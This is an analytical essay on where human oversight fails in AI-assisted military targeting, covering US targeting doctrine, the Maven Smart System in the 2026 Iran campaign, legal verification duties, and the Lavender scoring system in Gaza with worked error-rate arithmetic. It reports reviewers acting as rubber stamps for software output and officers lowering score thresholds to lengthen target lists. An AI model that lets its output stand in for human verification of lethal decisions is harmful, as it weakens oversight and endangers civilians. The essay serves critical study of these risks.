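# Where human oversight can fail in AI-assisted targeting: identifying targets, estimating civilian harm, and autonomy after launch

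## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and match a weapon, or some other response, to it. Militaries now hand parts of that process to artificial intelligence. Software picks out possible targets in satellite images and intercepted communications, helps staff forecast how many civilians a strike will harm, and steers some weapons after launch. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a campaign group's account of a fictional strike, places such technology in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. ("Kill chain" is the military phrase for the steps from detecting a target to hitting it.)

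A human commander stays formally in charge throughout. Human oversight means that this commander, or someone on the staff, can check the software's output and stop the attack if the output is wrong. The check differs depending on where in the process the software is used.

### A planned strike

The United States publishes much of its targeting procedure, so its process is the easiest to follow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, which the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still lists. Staff can work on several phases at once.

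Suppose an enemy radar station guides air-defence missiles, and a US commander wants it out of action before aircraft fly over. The commander first sets objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets. Analysts then study the whole air-defence network to learn which radars feed which missile batteries, and how long the enemy would need to repair each one. Much of this happens in peacetime. The regional commands keep target databases for their parts of the world, and a new campaign can draw on them.

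An analyst who thinks the radar matters nominates it as a target and opens an electronic folder. The folder holds imagery, coordinates, a description of what the site does, and legal notes. Much of this comes from a shared intelligence database, which in 2018 was the Modernized Integrated Database. The database covers installations, military forces and population centres worldwide. It also stores the target lists, so people at every later step work from the same records.

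The next step may be target vetting, an optional step in US practice that reviews whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. The commander asks the intelligence agencies to vet targets that have a high risk of being mischaracterized or that may serve both military and civilian purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would leave the agencies too few analysts for the risky cases. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' findings.

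Every planned target does go through validation, in which a board or similar body compares it with the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. This is the step closest to target verification, the check that the particular person or object is a lawful military target. A military lawyer advises here and should be available at every other stage. Three legal duties matter most:

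- **Distinction:** attackers must tell military targets apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the military ones.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution:** attackers must take feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one.

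Staff also check the radar and its surroundings against the no-strike list, which names places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. If the enemy has moved troops into a listed building, the commander must have it taken off the list before anyone can lawfully authorize a strike on it.

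Specialists then work out which weapon would disable the radar. They consider the size and hardness of the structure, the fuse, and the angle at which the weapon would fall, and they normally offer several options in order of effectiveness. Each option needs its own collateral-damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects, because the expected harm can vary with the weapon, even for the same radar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the decision to strike will not rest "on quantified casualty estimates alone", and they send cases above a set level of concern to the secretary of defense or the president.

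Next, the target goes to the commander for approval, normally as part of a list. The air, land and naval commands nominate targets, and planners merge the nominations into one draft in order of priority, drawing a line where the available aircraft and munitions run out. The commander accepts, rejects or changes the draft. Orders then go to the units, whose own planners check again that the radar is at the location given in the folder and that hitting it still serves the plan, before someone launches the weapon.

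Afterwards, analysts assess the damage to the radar, how the weapon performed and any harm to civilians, and they recommend a second strike if the first one failed. This last phase informs the next round of nominations and is also where a mistaken strike ought to come to light. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is much less about whether a human or a machine made the decision than about whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

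### A target that appears during operations

Some targets are available too briefly for the full cycle. A drone crew may see a missile launcher leave a hangar at noon and expect it to be gone by one o'clock. US doctrine calls the response dynamic targeting, as opposed to the deliberate targeting of the radar. It divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

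Finding the launcher means detecting something that might be a target. Fixing it means confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and estimating how long it will stay exposed. Sensors then track it. In the fourth step, called "target", staff validate the launcher, consult the no-strike list, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and get a decision. This step has to include most of the work that took days or weeks for the radar. The last two steps are engagement and a first look at the damage.

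Strikes on dynamic targets must meet the same legal requirements and general standards of care with intelligence as planned strikes, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack it. They count the target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can carry out every step from finding the target to engaging it, with a much shorter approval process.

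Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in the time available. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns against taking "deliberate" to mean buildings and "dynamic" to mean vehicles. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a bridge they meant to destroy at a set hour may have to be hit at once if enemy troops reach it early.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

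AI enters this sequence in two forms. One is a decision-support system, which gives people assessments or recommendations but does not itself apply force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put all their targeting automation in this category, and in 2018 they warned staff against relying on it for targeting expertise. Such a system can propose the radar as a target, but a person still has to order the attack and a separate weapon has to carry it out.

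An autonomous weapon both picks the target and applies the force. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It still counts as semi-autonomous if it steers itself, even after losing its radio link. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

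The directive also has a category in between, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A weapon with a human "in the loop" does not attack a target until a person approves, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can run the whole engagement while a person watches and can intervene, so it goes ahead if the operator does nothing. This is closest to the operator-supervised category.

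The same hardware can be used with a human in the loop or on the loop. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive cited by Just Security. The category therefore depends on orders and settings as much as on engineering. People also use these terms for decision-support software, where an officer who approves a proposed target is in the loop. This means only that the officer can refuse the target, regardless of how much they know about it.

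These definitions are being revised. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. But the directive covers weapons, and more and more of the automation is in the planning software used before them.

### The Maven Smart System and the Iran campaign

The main example of such software is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that the data-analysis company Palantir built for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone footage and flag possible militant hideouts. The project used object detection, in which engineers train an image-recognition model on labelled pictures until it can mark similar objects in new ones.

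*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven now merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other feeds into one picture of the battlefield. In late 2024 the military added Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Commanders can ask the combined system to list targets such as missile batteries or communications nodes and rank them by strategic importance. The software also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a route and munitions. After the attack, it can review the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

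Language models can also summarize the material given to the person who approves a strike. In the fictional strike Airwars constructed, software translates an intercepted text message, sorts a man's social media posts, and then generates the intelligence report that the commander signs off on.

In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that no single tool automated the whole targeting process. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that officers could identify a target, choose a course of action and set it in motion "all from one system". *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley has since put the number of older systems Maven replaced at "six, eight, ten". More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Anthropic's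 Claude had a place in Maven, but by May 2026 the government had barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had turned to OpenAI and others.

For all this, Maven remains a decision-support system. It recommends, and officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 indicates the pace of strikes that Maven can support. O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Klare cites a White House accounting of 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day. By July, according to Axios, the head of US Central Command was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

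Sources citing the Washington Post differ on whether the first-day figure of about 1,000 counts targets struck or targets put forward by software. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the newspaper on 1,000 targets struck. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) cites it for roughly 1,000 targets that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize. Kane and Chaudhry add that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

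A thousand targets in a day comes to one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many teams work in parallel and analysts may have built some of the target folders months or years before. This preparation helps less later in a campaign, when the software is drawing up new lists from the previous day's damage reports.

### Three points where checking can fail

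Set against the sequence, AI bears on human checking at three places.

| Stage | What people decide | What AI can supply | Checking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination, vetting, validation, no-strike list | Whether this is a lawful target | Detected objects, ranked lists, translations | 1. Identifying the target |
| Choice of weapon, collateral-damage estimate | Which weapon to use and how much harm to expect | Weapon pairings, inputs to the estimate | 2. Estimating civilian harm |
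| Approval | Whether to strike | Proposed courses of action | Relies on 1 and 2 |
| Launch and flight | Whether to release the weapon or call it off | Target recognition, onboard steering | 3. Autonomy after launch |
| Damage assessment | Whether to strike again | Review of damage reports, new lists | Feeds back into 1 |

At the first point, a reviewer has an entry on a list and must establish what information it is based on and how old that information is. Central Command's preliminary assessment of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, pointed to maps that did not show that the building had been converted to civilian use.

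The second point concerns a forecast of the number of deaths. An officer can judge from a photograph whether the target is a radar, but can check the forecast only by examining what went into it, such as who was thought to be in the nearby buildings at that hour.

After launch, people can fulfil the duty to call off an attack only if someone can still see the target and communicate with the weapon. An autonomous weapon may be out of contact when it compares what its sensors detect with its target profile, the measurable description of what it should attack. In that case, any human check has to happen before launch, when the person checking may not know which object the weapon will find.

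## What it takes to verify a target

Verifying a target means establishing from evidence that the particular person or object is a lawful target, whereas approving it means authorizing an attack on it. An officer of the right rank can approve a target after only glancing at a screen. An analyst may spend a week confirming that a building houses a command post without having the authority to approve any target.

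Verification is a legal duty that staff meet or fail to meet through their work across several procedural steps, such as vetting, validation and approval.

### The legal duty

The duty to verify a target comes from *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the protocol does not protect it. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally treat the duty as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

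The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces the word "feasible" to a compromise. One draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly, and British negotiators objected that nobody could promise that. The final rule instead requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. An attacker who does so and still hits a school by mistake has not broken this rule, but skipping a feasible check breaks it even if the target turns out to be a real command post. What counts as feasible depends on both humanitarian and military considerations, including the danger to troops who would have to go and look, and competing demands on surveillance aircraft.

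The duty to verify applies to each individual target. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but an attacker must still verify that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a lorry. International judges took the same approach in the case of Pavle Strugar, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The defence could not rely on the mere possibility that enemy forces were inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

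Nor does a place on an approved list discharge the duty. Under Danish and Norwegian military manuals, staff must keep reassessing a listed target until the attack, and Norwegian forces who lose sight of a person have to identify him again. (Lawyers disagree about what this means once an autonomous weapon is in the air.)

### How certain an attacker must be

Under Article 50(1) of the protocol, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), attackers who are unsure whether an object is being used for military action must presume that it is not, but only if the object is normally dedicated to civilian purposes. This presumption covers objects such as houses, schools and places of worship, but not radar stations.

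Neither article fixes how much doubt is enough. Sari collects the main answers:

| Source | How certain the attacker must be |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the protocol | Must seek more information "even if there is only slight doubt" |
| France, Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | Must give the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial" |
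| United States | Honest, good-faith belief, with "mere speculation" not enough |

These standards are far apart. Norway's rule is a minimum, but an armed force that treated it as sufficient could attack 1,000 targets at 51 percent confidence each and expect about 490 of them to be wrong. The Red Cross commentary is too strict. Its critics argue that intelligence in war is almost never complete, so an attacker who waited until not even slight doubt remained would rarely attack.

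Sari thinks the required certainty depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm that a misidentification would do, so looking for one threshold is a mistake. An attacker can justify acting on weaker evidence against a launcher about to fire on a town than against a suspected storehouse that will still be there next week. This seems right, and it means that no single cut-off on a software confidence score can satisfy the law in every case.

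Until 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained "no legal presumption of civilian status", as quoted by Lawfare. Its drafters worried that a presumption would increase the risk to civilians. Leading experts called the position a "clear error", according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), from West Point's Lieber Institute. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both civilians and warfighters.

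The new presumption changes less than its wording suggests. It is a starting point for good-faith judgment, and the US Department of Defense said when announcing it that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance". They need some information indicating that a target is a military objective, but the manual does not specify how much. A label from targeting software appears to count as such information. How far a commander may rely on it therefore depends on another part of the 2023 revision, which lists feasible precautions. The first is to review how accurate and reliable the supporting information is.

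### Four parts of one duty

Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target legally, and singling out the actual person or object that the weapon will hit. He calls the last one individuation.

Suppose software marks a vehicle beside a farmhouse as a rocket launcher. Someone has to gather information about the vehicle and the activity around it. Someone must then judge how reliable that information is, considering how old the image is, how often the software confuses launchers with lorries, and whether the enemy has been using decoys. The next step is to decide whether the target is a military objective under the law. An enemy rocket launcher is one by its nature, but the farmhouse becomes one only if soldiers are using it or intend to. Finally, just before the attack, someone must confirm that the vehicle in view is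 still the one that was assessed. If the launcher drove off an hour ago and the farmer has parked his lorry there, the attack will hit the wrong object even if the first three steps were done correctly.

Sari then maps the elements onto NATO's targeting procedure and finds that no single step contains all four. Analysts gather information while they build the target folder, and a quality-control stage tests its reliability. Validation supplies the legal characterization, but officers validate the folder, sometimes weeks before the attack. The commander's approval confirms that characterization, also before the final step. Only that step, positive identification, connects the folder to what is on the ground, because it requires recognizing the specific target immediately before the attack. So in a planned strike, even a careful review by the commander cannot complete the verification.

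American practice is weak on the second element because vetting is optional. If nobody sends a target to the intelligence agencies, the people who built its folder may be the only ones who check the folder's sources.

### Conditions for a real check

The legal elements describe the result. For a human check on software to contribute to it, the person checking needs four things.

The first condition is information that does not come from the software's output. Suppose 90 of the 100 entries on a list are correct. A reviewer with no other information who refuses ten entries at random will, on average, remove nine correct entries and one wrong one, leaving the list still 10 percent wrong. If separate evidence lets the reviewer catch eight of the ten errors while also refusing nine correct entries, the remaining list has 83 entries and two errors, an error rate of about 2 percent. Refusing the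 entries with the lowest scores may also improve the list, but the software could apply that cut-off by itself. Under the Danish manual, the intelligence behind a target should likewise consist of several types of information, preferably independent ones. Three reports that all derive from one intercepted phone are closer to one source than to three.

The second requirement is competence. A reviewer has to know what a launcher looks like from above, what makes a farmhouse a lawful target, and where the software tends to go wrong. This knowledge depends partly on how the software is designed. The April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends that developers let users see how inputs led to an output, how much weight each dataset carried, and how current it was.

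The third is time, both to get missing information and to read what is already there. How much time there is depends partly on staff. If a check takes one analyst two hours, the roughly 340 targets a day of the Iran campaign would need 85 analysts working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. An armed force can keep up a high tempo and still check its targets if it pays for enough analysts. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp's view that states must build up their information-gathering in proportion to their resources. On that view, a state that had cut its checking staff would find it harder to argue that checking was not feasible.

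Recent American decisions have reduced the number of people who could check targets. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's own civilian-protection center. The center lost most of its employees and got rid of a database of records while building an AI assistant meant to speed up the work. This doesn't prove that any particular target went unchecked.

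Finally, a reviewer must have the power to stop an entry, or send it back for more evidence, and have that decision hold. The duty to call off a mistaken attack, in Article 57(2)(b), presupposes this power. The British manual places responsibility on anyone with discretion over how an attack proceeds, down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Someone who has to press "approve" has no discretion, so the duty rests with whoever designed the job that way. A formal power to refuse also means little if using it ends careers. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct, and that he replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. More junior lawyers might reasonably conclude that refusing could put their own jobs at risk.

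### Two reviewers

Imagine a reviewer whose screen shows only a score of 0.87 and a pin on a map. She is an experienced officer, has an hour for each entry and may refuse any of them. She can notice that the pin is on a hospital or in the sea, but she can't tell what the score measures, which sources went into it, or whether the object is still there. Most of the hour doesn't help her, because the screen gives her nothing more to examine. Her approval puts an officer's authority behind the software's conclusion without confirming that it is correct.

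A second reviewer has imagery from twenty minutes ago and the original source reports, with their dates. He can see that the vehicle has a launch rail, that two of the three reports come from the same informant, and that the third is a month old. He can also ask for another drone pass. These checks make up most of verification, but someone must still confirm the vehicle just before the weapon arrives.

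The second reviewer can easily lose his advantage, though. If he has only thirty seconds per entry, he will do roughly what the first reviewer does. If a language model has summarized the source reports, he is checking one machine output against another unless he opens the originals. Imagery also helps less when the target is a person. A clear picture of a man entering a house does not establish that he is a fighter, so that judgment depends entirely on the reports.

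The ICRC uses the term "human rubber stamp" for this failure, in which someone attacks based solely on the system's output instead of weighing all the information reasonably available. The first reviewer fails in this way, though she is not to blame.

### Does approval amount to control?

Defenders of military AI often answer worries about it by pointing out that a person approves every target. To get from there to the claim that a person controls every strike takes three further premises:

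1. A person approves every target.
2. That person can tell a wrong target from a right one.
3. That person will refuse the wrong ones.
4. The weapon hits what the person approved.

Premise 1 may be literally true and still mean little, because one signature on a target list can cover many entries that the commander has not opened. Premise 2 fails for the reviewer with the pin and the score. Premise 3 requires that the reviewer has real power to refuse and is willing to use it. Experiments on how people respond to machine advice provide evidence about that willingness. Premise 4 fails whenever the target moves or its use changes between approval and impact.

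Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that programmers, the workers who label training data, and the staff who set the parameters have all shaped the outcome before the entry reaches an officer. They have some control over the strike, and the officer who approves may not know what they chose.

A serious objection is that if relying on an analyst counts as control, relying on software should too, because commanders have never been able to recheck what their staff bring them. Drawing on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, Ekelhof (2018) estimated in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Commanders see the result of that work. They do not re-interview the informant or re-measure the photograph, and the law has never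 required them to.

A commander can question a human analyst, who can explain how she knows something, mention a detail that bothers her, and face consequences for carelessness. A language model can also produce explanations, but these are more output from the same system and need checking too. A fault in one model can repeat across hundreds of entries on the same day, while a tired analyst gets a handful wrong. This difference is smaller when analysts share a training course and a database, because they then share mistakes too.

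Software is easier to trust than human analysts in one respect, because engineers can run it on thousands of old cases and count the errors. Few commanders have such figures for their analysts. Bo's article is a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who stresses how badly human judgment performs under bias, emotion and the pressure of combat. Ekelhof thought autonomous technology could increase human control by providing a better picture of the battlefield, or cause an unacceptable loss of that control, depending on how armed forces introduced it.

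The analogy between relying on software and relying on a human analyst shows that the commander need not personally verify each target. But relying on an analyst worked, when it did, because the analyst had looked at the evidence. If software replaces the analyst and the commander's habits don't change, there may be nobody in the chain who has looked at the evidence.

### Testing the system instead of the entry

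The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether people must verify targets themselves if the software has passed good enough tests. The ICRC holds that the law requires people to determine whether an attack is lawful. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that nobody can reduce a judgment about a person's status to numerical values. For Sari, the question is whether the machine does the job to the required standard. Article 57 is addressed to those who plan or decide upon an attack, but he finds nothing in it that requires humans to do every part of the work. He argues that software would be applying the rule on doubt if it held back whenever its confidence fell below a set level.

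Even on Sari's more permissive view, a test result has limited use. Suppose a system was right in about 95 percent of its test cases and now produces 1,000 entries. If it performs as well in the field, about 50 entries are wrong, and the test doesn't show which ones. Like an informant's track record, the result is evidence of how reliable a source is, so it contributes to the second of the four elements, but it can't show that a family moved into a particular building last week.

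Test results may also stop applying. The ICRC points out that training data can lose its value soon after fighting begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. It recommends retesting whenever the intended use changes or results in the field disappoint. Judging those results requires someone to find out after a strike what the target was. According to Bo, states have not agreed on how accurate an autonomous weapon has to be.

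How far testing can replace human verification depends on the target. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature and emits a recognizable signal, so identifying that signal reliably settles most of the legal question. For a house, or for a man whose phone records resemble a fighter's, the software often hasn't measured the facts that determine whether the target is lawful. On Sari's own reading, "everything feasible" requires people to take part when they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, other things being equal. A good test score doesn't remove that obligation, though it can help a short-staffed headquarters decide which entries to examine first.

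## People on AI-generated lists: scores, thresholds and error rates

A fighter who lives at home and wears no uniform looks like his neighbours, so an armed force looking for him from a distance has to infer that he is a fighter from his phone, contacts and movements. Software can make that inference about a whole population at once by scoring each person on how closely their data resemble those of known fighters.

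The best-documented example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) made it public, based on the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The military disputes much of their account, but some problems with AI-generated lists are arithmetical and arise regardless of who is right about Lavender.

### How a person gets a score

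Engineers start with training examples, who are people intelligence officers already believe to be members of the armed group. They then collect facts about everyone in the population, called features, such as whom a person phones, which chat groups they have joined and how often they change their number. A machine-learning model finds which features are more common among the training examples than among everyone else. The more of these features a person has, the higher their score. Someone sets a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list.

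In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain known members of the group being sought and many people of unknown status, but no confirmed civilians.

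This makes errors hard to count. When the model flags an unlabelled person, that person may be a hidden fighter or the flag may be a mistake, and the data don't show which. Engineers can still estimate the error rate if they assume that the known fighters are typical of all fighters, but that assumption is doubtful for Gaza. A senior officer, identified only as B., told +972 Magazine that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked the junior operatives whom the army now wanted to find.

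The features that raise a person's score need not involve fighting. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald also ran, reports that a person's Lavender score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often switched addresses and phone numbers. In wartime, civilians do these things too. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. After that, a new address was very weak evidence that someone was a militant, but a model fitted to peacetime data would still raise a person's score for moving unless engineers retrained it.

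The choice of training examples matters as much. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on rescue workers' phone records will flag more people who communicate like them.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the score as a statistical "likeness" to the known cases, converted to a scale of 1 to 100. It isn't necessarily a probability, so a score of 80 doesn't have to mean that 80 in 100 such people are fighters. To establish that, someone would have to take many people who scored about 80 and check how many were fighters.

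### What the cut-off does to the error rate

Imagine a territory where software screens 1,000,000 people, 30,000 of them fighters. It detects 90 percent of the fighters, or 27,000. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 970,000 civilians, which adds 9,700 false positives. The list then has 36,700 entries, and 26 percent of them are wrong. (These figures are invented, and their closeness to the reported length of Lavender's list is no evidence about Lavender.)

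The share of entries that are correct is the positive predictive value:

**PPV = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Here *p* is the proportion of the population who are fighters, *d* the proportion of fighters the system detects, and *f* the proportion of civilians it wrongly flags. With *p* = 0.03, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, about 74% of the people flagged are fighters.

Wrongly flagging even 1 percent of civilians puts many of them on the list, because they outnumber fighters by 32 to one. If only 10,000 of the million people were fighters, a system with the same error rates would list 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so more than half the entries would be wrong. To bring the share of wrong entries down to about 10 percent in the original case, the system would have to flag only 0.3 percent of civilians while still detecting 90 percent of fighters. That would take a better model, because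 raising the cut-off on the existing one would remove fighters from the list as well as civilians.

Moving the cut-off on a single model might look like this:

| Cut-off | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Length of list | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 (50%) | 485 (0.05%) | 15,485 | 3% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 36,700 | 26% |
| Low | 29,100 (97%) | 38,800 (4%) | 67,900 | 57% |

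The averages in the last column understate the error rate among the names added when an officer lowers the cut-off to get a longer list. Going from the middle cut-off to the low one adds 2,100 fighters and 29,100 civilians, so 93 percent of the new entries are civilians, because most of the easily recognized fighters are already on the list. Even under Norway's more-likely-than-not standard, an attacker could not justify striking these people on the score alone.

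### How Lavender's list was used

According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army in earlier wars used the term "human target" only for senior commanders whom it might kill at home. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and phone, and find out when he was home. Staff could do this for a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. There were tens of thousands of them, and the army could not name most of them.

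Lavender, which supplied the names, drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost all of them. At its peak, B. said, it produced 37,000 potential targets. The number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". On days when no one left on the list had a high enough rating, officers attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more targets. At the broadest definition, police officers and civil defence workers started to appear on the list. The 37,000 figure is therefore the number of people listed at one threshold, and it doesn't show how many of them the army attacked.

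About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved general use of the list. From that point, the sources said, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the system had selected someone.

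For supposed junior militants, the remaining check was whether the target was a man, on the reasoning that the armed wings had no women. B. said he could usually tell by listening to a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each person, checked dozens a day, and said that as a human he contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

The voice is evidence from outside the software, but it shows only the person's sex. If half of the 9,700 wrongly flagged civilians in the imagined territory were women, the check would remove those 4,850 women and leave 15 percent of the list wrong. A model trained on male fighters would probably flag mostly men, so the real improvement would be smaller. The check also cannot catch the error B. called the most common, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man.

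Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error". B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about human judgment, because nobody has published an error rate for the older manual process, so we can't say that Lavender's was higher. But the manual process produced far fewer names, so it would have put fewer civilians on the list even with a worse error rate.

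### What the 90 percent figure measured

Because the staff sampled people Lavender had already selected, the 90 percent figure is an estimate of positive predictive value, the share of listed people who were correctly identified. This can differ greatly from the system's accuracy across the whole population. In the imagined territory, software that correctly classified 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians would list 97,000 civilians and 27,000 fighters, so 78 percent of its entries would be wrong. A list with 10 percent errors is a good technical result by comparison.

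A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly listed. If the staff estimated that rate by checking a sample of 300 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly listed.

The larger doubts are about what the sample represents. It covered the list at one cut-off, and officers later lowered the cut-off, which adds entries that are more likely to be wrong than the average entry. The sample was also taken before more people fled and more phones changed hands. Finally, the staff had to compare Lavender's labels with other evidence about the same men. If that evidence came from the same intercepted phones, it could match a label that was wrong.

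### From a name to a house

The army used tracking programs, one of them called Where's Daddy?, to find the people on its lists. The programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them appeared to have entered his home. Abraham reports that the army usually attacked at night, with the family present, because homes were the easiest places to locate people. An officer could put hundreds of names into the system and wait. One source added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and later said it seemed "a serious decision".

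Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military was using a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. The organization considers phone location too inaccurate to show that a specific person is in a specific place. The cell towers a phone can reach indicate only its approximate position, and someone else may have the phone.

These errors compound. If the label, the match between man and phone, and the man's apparent location are each right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, all three are right in only about 73 percent of cases. Checking just before the strike that the man is inside would catch many of the failures. According to Abraham's sources, officers sometimes skipped that check and the bomb hit a house the target had left. The army's rules also allowed a set number of civilian deaths for each junior militant, so a family being in the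 house did not by itself stop an attack.

### Disputed accounts of the review

The Israeli military, or IDF, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

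The military's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 presentation, in which an officer from its intelligence service described ranking people and choosing a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The operation he cited was from 2021, so the military may have used the scores differently later. The statement describes the review that the directives require, but it isn't evidence that officers followed them in October 2023.

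Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems, and their accounts were more mixed. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommended targets. Before the war, the military required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and it reduced this to one at the outset of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person considered halving the work acceptable in a war, but said that it was sometimes cut entirely.

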